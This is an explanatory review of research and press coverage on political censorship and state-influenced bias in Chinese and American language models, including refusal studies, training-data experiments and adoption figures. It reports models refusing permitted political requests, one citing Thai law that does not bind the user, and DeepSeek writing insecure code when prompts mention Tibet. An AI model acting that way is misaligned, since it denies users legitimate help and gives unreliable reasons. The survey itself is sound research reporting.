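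The distinction isn't perfect. Developers also train models to admit ignorance, and Pan and Xu's refusal phrases include "I do not know" and "I do not have", so some of the refusals they counted may have reflected a real lack of information. Filtering can also produce inaccurate answers. Even so, if missing data were the only cause of the refusals, BaiChuan's training data would have to lack the information needed to answer 60% of the questions but contain enough to answer most of the rest correctly.

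### Chinese text in American models

American companies do not train their models to satisfy the Chinese regulator, so researchers can use those models to study the effect of training data more or less on its own. Common Crawl is an enormous public collection of web pages that developers use for training. Ahmed and Knockel, in *The Impact of Online Censorship on LLMs*, searched it for 326 websites that follow Chinese censorship rules and found pages from all but one, the website of Macao's government.

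*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) put identical questions to seven American models in both the simplified characters of mainland China and the traditional characters of Taiwan and Hong Kong. This avoids the translation problem in Pan and Xu's comparison, because the grammar and words are the same in both versions. When asked about the Uyghurs, ChatGPT mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people in simplified characters but described camps, surveillance and genocide in traditional characters.

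Ahmed and colleagues trained a classifier to measure such differences across many answers. It distinguished censored from uncensored Chinese text with 91% accuracy. They also compared refusals, sentiment and word associations. Every model showed signs of what they call censorship bias on at least one measure. Asking in English for an answer in Chinese reduced the bias without removing it.

The cause could still be broader than censorship. People in Taiwan and mainland China would probably write differently about the Uyghurs or Taiwan even without censorship. The comparison shows that American models absorb the difference between the two bodies of text, but not how much of that difference comes from censorship.

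Waight and colleagues, whose team includes both Yang and Roberts, came closer to isolating the state's role. They collected about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, then searched CulturaX, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl, for long passages with the same wording. More than 3.1 million Chinese documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning particular leaders and political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the copied text.

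Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the models had memorized text from state media. They gave the models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from this text. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, which suggests that their training data included those phrases.

The team then ran an experiment on Llama 2, whose training data included little Chinese text. They trained it further on scripted state news, on other state-controlled news about similar events, or on ordinary Chinese web pages. After 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favorable to China's government than the original model's. The other two kinds of text also pushed it in that direction, but less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered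 that it was, but after 64,000 scripted articles it called China a democracy.

Commercial models showed a similar pattern. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers to questions about China, without knowing which came from a Chinese prompt and which from an English one. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favorable to the government 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was about half. With an LLM as judge, the figure for questions about China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. The results were similar for questions that real users had asked.

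A comparison of 37 countries whose languages are spoken mainly within their borders also fits the training-data explanation. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favorably in the local language than in English. This is only a correlation, and Waight and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a commercial model trained without state-influenced text for comparison. The Llama experiment is the best causal evidence, although companies may train their models differently.

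Pan and Xu also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. In Chinese, both models were clearly more favorable to the government, yet they refused almost none of Pan and Xu's 145 questions. State-influenced training data can evidently slant a model's answers without making it refuse. The China models may have learned from a much larger share of such text. But in the experiment with Llama 2, such text produced praise for "people's democracy", which gives no reason to think that more of it would produce refusals.

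### Refusals outside China's rules

A model's refusal to criticize China's leaders is not necessarily evidence of a government order. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models to write protest flyers and critical poems about governments and leaders. Its report, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), found that the models refused 34% of requests about places that restrict political speech and 14% of requests about freer ones. The Board sent the requests from Australia, mostly to American models, though it also tested DeepSeek.

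According to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press report, the questions were in English. The restrictive group was Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, and the freer group was Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States.

The models differ widely, which the averages don't show. *AI models can't hallucinate away Chinese censorship* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping but wrote all five against Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests for critical material about any country.

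Some models cited local law when refusing requests. Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticize Thailand's king, citing the country's ban on insulting the monarchy, which does not bind a user in Australia. The Board warns that such explanations are unreliable. It could not determine the cause of the refusals, but lists biased training data, safety training, deliberate restrictions, or a combination as possibilities.

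These refusals weaken one step in Pan and Xu's argument, because they show that a model can refuse to criticize Xi even when its developer isn't subject to the Chinese regulator. But writing a protest flyer is a different task from explaining who a dissident is. When the Board asked for opinions about governments instead of flyers and poems, it found no significant difference in refusal rates between the two groups of countries. American models' refusals to help with political action therefore do little to explain why DeepSeek refused more than a third of Pan and Xu's requests for basic information.

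### How both causes can operate at once

Missing data and deliberate restriction affect different stages of a model's development, so both can shape the same model. A model can learn little about a particular dissident in pre-training and then learn in post-training to refuse questions about dissidents in general. It apologizes when it recognizes a question as forbidden, but otherwise it answers from whatever it has learned and may invent facts. DeepSeek's results in Pan and Xu's study look like this mixture, with many refusals and many completely inaccurate answers.

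The two causes can also be hard to tell apart in principle. The Interim Measures cover training data as well as answers, and the regulator listed BaiChuan's removal of questionable data sources among the results of its 2025 campaign. If a company removes text about Tiananmen to satisfy the regulator, the resulting gap in the training data is a deliberate restriction. Censorship from years earlier can leave the same gap without the company doing anything.

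Researchers could learn more by asking the same open-weight model Pan and Xu's questions before and after post-training. Refusals that appeared only afterward would suggest that post-training caused them. If both versions lacked the same facts, that would point to the pretraining data, though researchers would still need the company's records to know whether it had removed those facts from the data or never collected them.

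## How universities, the press and policy writers used the findings

The study's own summaries differ in how much uncertainty about cause they convey. Pan and Xu's abstract includes both of their main cautions, that other factors may explain part of the gap and that the study doesn't establish a cause. The significance statement, a short summary for readers outside the field, omits both and says that the study "reveals how state regulations can influence AI outputs".

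The paper's title adds to the problem because it uses the word "censorship", which implies a government mandate under Pan and Xu's definition. A journalist who writes that the study found censorship repeats the title but claims more than the abstract supports.

### In the news

Desmarais (2026) reported the results for Euronews three days after publication in *China's AI chatbots censor politically sensitive questions, study finds*. The headline presents censorship as the finding, but the opening sentence says only that the chatbots "may be censored". Desmarais also notes that not all the differences come from state pressure, since Chinese models may learn from different data. The article omits the stronger caution that the study establishes no causal link.

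Desmarais gives figures for inaccuracy but none for refusals, the study's best-supported result. The article describes Chinese models in general as less accurate, although its own figures for BaiChuan and ChatGLM don't support this. It also calls those two "leading" chatbots without mentioning that the researchers tested them in 2023.

By the summer, some of the press had turned to American models. Osmonbekov wrote in Fortune that regulators and researchers had spent a year warning about the censorship "baked in" to models like DeepSeek. The article then discusses the Oversight Board's tests and Waight and colleagues' work on training data, but does not mention Pan and Xu. Osmonbekov cautions that neither piece of research shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated the American companies.

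Zuckerman's September 2026 essay for Prospect, *How AI learned to love the Chinese Communist Party*, also built on Waight and colleagues' work. Zuckerman wrote that we might expect Chinese models to favor the government "because they've been ordered to do so". Zuckerman treats this causal claim as common knowledge, but Pan and Xu said their study could not establish it.

### Stanford's publications

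Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies reproduces Pan and Xu's abstract on its website, so readers there see the warning about cause.

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) published *How Disruptive Is DeepSeek?* on 13 February 2025, a year before Pan's study appeared and twelve days before PNAS Nexus received the manuscript. It collects the views of nine senior fellows, not including Pan. Most wrote about cost, open research and competition with China. Only Michele Elam, a humanities professor, raised censorship, arguing that DeepSeek "controls the keys to our imagination through its preemptive censorship". She was writing about the arts and cited no tests. The computer scientist Christopher Manning predicted that more American companies would start building Chinese models into their own products.

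Manning returned to the subject that December in a policy brief written with four co-authors for HAI and DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) wrote mainly about the performance, licensing and spread of China's open-weight models, and discussed censorship briefly near the end. They argued that China's content rules affect a developer's work from the collection of training data onward, and could influence what users see around the world. But they added that others had found the restrictions fairly easy to remove and that many adopters, especially businesses, "are not deterred by potential model censorship". The brief came out two months before Pan and Xu's article, so it could not draw on the published results.

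### Think tanks

A July 2026 analysis by CEIAS, a Slovak think tank, cites "the 2026 PNAS Nexus study" and reports that Chinese models refused between 30% and 60% of the time, compared with 0–3% for Western ones. The range is right for BaiChuan, DeepSeek and Ernie Bot but leaves out ChatGLM, which refused only 10% of the time and is the one model that predates the Interim Measures. This makes the Chinese models look more alike than they were. The analysis also describes all 145 questions as politically sensitive, though Pan and Xu chose 30 of them because they were less sensitive, and it omits their caution about inferring cause.

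CEIAS then ran its own test in April 2026. It asked DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5 the same 40 questions about 36 countries, and separately about Taiwan, on subjects from food to political opposition. Anthropic's Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3 according to how far unnecessary material about China had displaced the country in the question. When asked how Australia views the international order, for example, Kimi's answer began with Australia but soon turned to China's commitment to peaceful development "under the leadership of the Communist Party".

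In English, 551 of the 5,760 answers, or just under 10%, scored 2 or 3. On the ten most affected topics, the rate was 24% in English and 59% in Chinese. GLM-5's rate rose from 8% in English to 62% in Chinese, while Qwen's was about 14% in both. Pan and Xu had found that language mattered much less than where a model came from. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because CEIAS measured official rhetoric rather than refusals, and training data could plausibly affect rhetoric more.

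CEIAS attributes the pattern to regulation more confidently than Pan and Xu do, writing that it "likely" stems from China's rules. One of those rules offers a plausible mechanism. To win approval, a model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of a 2,000-question test and refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions. Reciting the official line would help a model meet both requirements, since it is politically safe and doesn't count as a refusal.

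But Qwen and GLM-5 face the same rules and changed the subject much less often in English, so regulation can't be the whole explanation. The test included no American models for comparison and asked each question only once in each language. CEIAS reached the models through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes questions to various providers, some of which may add their own instructions.

Other policy writers made similar arguments without using the study. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, published by the Jamestown Foundation on 6 March, argued that Chinese models restrict political information and carry those restrictions abroad. Wang drew evidence from NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, the China Media Project and European assessments. Wang described the Communist Party's information control as "embedded" in the models,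 while Pan and Xu were more hesitant about cause.

*China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment published four days later, doesn't name the study either. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, wrote that the AI tools that censor social media have too few examples to learn from. To keep those examples scarce, Law advised Chinese users of foreign platforms to write plainly rather than copy the coded wordplay common inside China.

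### Official reports

No official document is known to cite the study, though a mention in congressional material would be easy to miss. The best-known official reports on DeepSeek predate the study. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main AI testing body, published its evaluation in September 2025. According to *DeepSeek for healthcare*, a medical article, CAISI found that DeepSeek posed security and censorship risks.

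The medical article includes its own example, in which DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was asked whether China's zero-Covid policy had violated civil liberties and replied that the policy was "scientifically based" and the measures "necessary and justified". Meinhardt and colleagues cited the same CAISI evaluation as evidence of a different problem, DeepSeek's weakness against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

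The US House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party published a report, "DeepSeek Unmasked". According to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026), the report accused DeepSeek of stealing from American models, spreading Beijing's propaganda and sending user data through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company. Several US agencies and states, along with Canada, Australia, the Czech Republic and Taiwan, had also barred employees from using DeepSeek on government devices. They acted mainly out of concern for data security, so evidence about censorship would probably have made little difference.

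The official finding closest to Pan and Xu's subject comes from Estonia's Foreign Intelligence Service, which said in its 2026 report that DeepSeek hides key information and inserts Chinese propaganda when asked about Estonia's security. That report inspired the CEIAS test.

### Does censorship put users off?

ChinaFile argues that censorship mostly doesn't hold Chinese models back. Before 2025, some experts expected that it would. Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford, predicted that Chinese models were unlikely to "approach the level of ChatGPT". DeepSeek's R1 then came close to the best American models, and many users evidently cared more about its price and performance than about whether it would discuss Tiananmen. One Reddit user complained that people who kept testing DeepSeek with political questions were slowing the service for everyone else.

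Carl Franzen, an editor at the technology site VentureBeat, told ChinaFile why companies might use Chinese models. He said companies use chatbots to answer questions like "Where is my order?", which have nothing to do with Chinese politics. They can also run an open-weight model on their own computers, which removes much of the worry about sending data to China.

*Chinese AI Models Face Global Trust Deficit Due to Censorship* (2026), a story from the Indian news agency IANS, presents the opposite case. It describes censorship as a "stability tax" on China's AI ambitions and reports that consumers and businesses overwhelmingly prefer American models. Its opening summary cites unnamed research that found Chinese models refuse more often and answer less accurately, which matches Pan and Xu's results. But its most prominent number, an 85% refusal rate for DeepSeek, matches Promptfoo's figure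 from early 2025.

The two sides can both point to figures on adoption:

| What the figure counts | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups that approach the investment firm a16z, according to one of its partners | 80% use a Chinese open model | ChinaFile |
| US businesses with a DeepSeek subscription, estimated from payments data | 0.1% | ChinaFile |
| The 50 generative AI apps with the most monthly users, August 2025 | 22 are Chinese, and 19 of those have most of their users outside China | ChinaFile |
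| Downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% for Chinese developers, 15.8% for American ones | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| Worldwide use in February 2026, measured in tokens (the pieces of text that models process) | More than half for Chinese models | Wang |
| Downloads of DeepSeek | Fell from 171 million to 35 million | *Chinese AI Models Face Global Trust Deficit Due to Censorship* |

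The first two rows measure different things, so both can be true. Downloading an open-weight model costs nothing, so a start-up that builds its product on one may never pay DeepSeek. Start-ups looking for investment are also a small and unusual group of businesses.

None of these figures shows why people chose or abandoned a model. DeepSeek's downloads could have fallen because the novelty wore off or because competitors improved. An economist at Ramp, the source of the payments data, told ChinaFile that some businesses had tried DeepSeek and then switched to cheap, capable American models. High adoption shows that censorship hasn't kept Chinese models out of the market, but they might have done even better without it.

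### Products built on Chinese models

Pan and Xu think censorship does more harm to people who want basic facts and don't realize that something is missing than to people who know a model is censored. In their view, politically informed users often ask sensitive questions just to test a chatbot and learn little from the answers. The Reddit user who was tired of Tiananmen questions is one of these informed users. Someone using a company's chatbot, by contrast, may not know which model it runs on.

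Pan and Xu warn that foreign companies building on Chinese models could spread censorship without meaning to. Their example is GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists built on Alibaba's Qwen, which had already raised concerns about censorship. Wang gives another example, from the China Media Project. A chatbot for Ugandan languages, also built on Qwen, repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government.

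Ordinary business tasks may also carry some risk. According to CEIAS, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt for a nonpolitical coding task included politically sensitive details, such as that the code was for use in Tibet. Few businesses would run into this kind of failure, but Franzen overlooks it.

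A company inherits less of the problem if it can remove the restrictions. ChinaFile reports that running DeepSeek locally gets around much of the censorship, but CEIAS notes that another study, R1dacted, found restrictions in locally run copies of R1 too. The American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it said it had modified to remove censorship and pro-Beijing bias. The China Media Project doubts that such efforts go far enough, because it found that even "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek still repeated official falsehoods, including about Taiwan's history.

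Developers can also train a new model on a Chinese model's answers, a method called distillation. Two reports from the summer of 2026 emphasize different outcomes. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, described a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A model distilled from it answered that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". Two weeks later, Staunstrup (2026), in *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI*, reported research showing that a model trained only on a Chinese model's answers can inherit some of its censorship, a result that had caused concern in Washington. The findings are compatible because a distilled model may pick up some restrictions and lose others. A company therefore can't rely on tests of the original model and would have to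 test its own product on sensitive questions.
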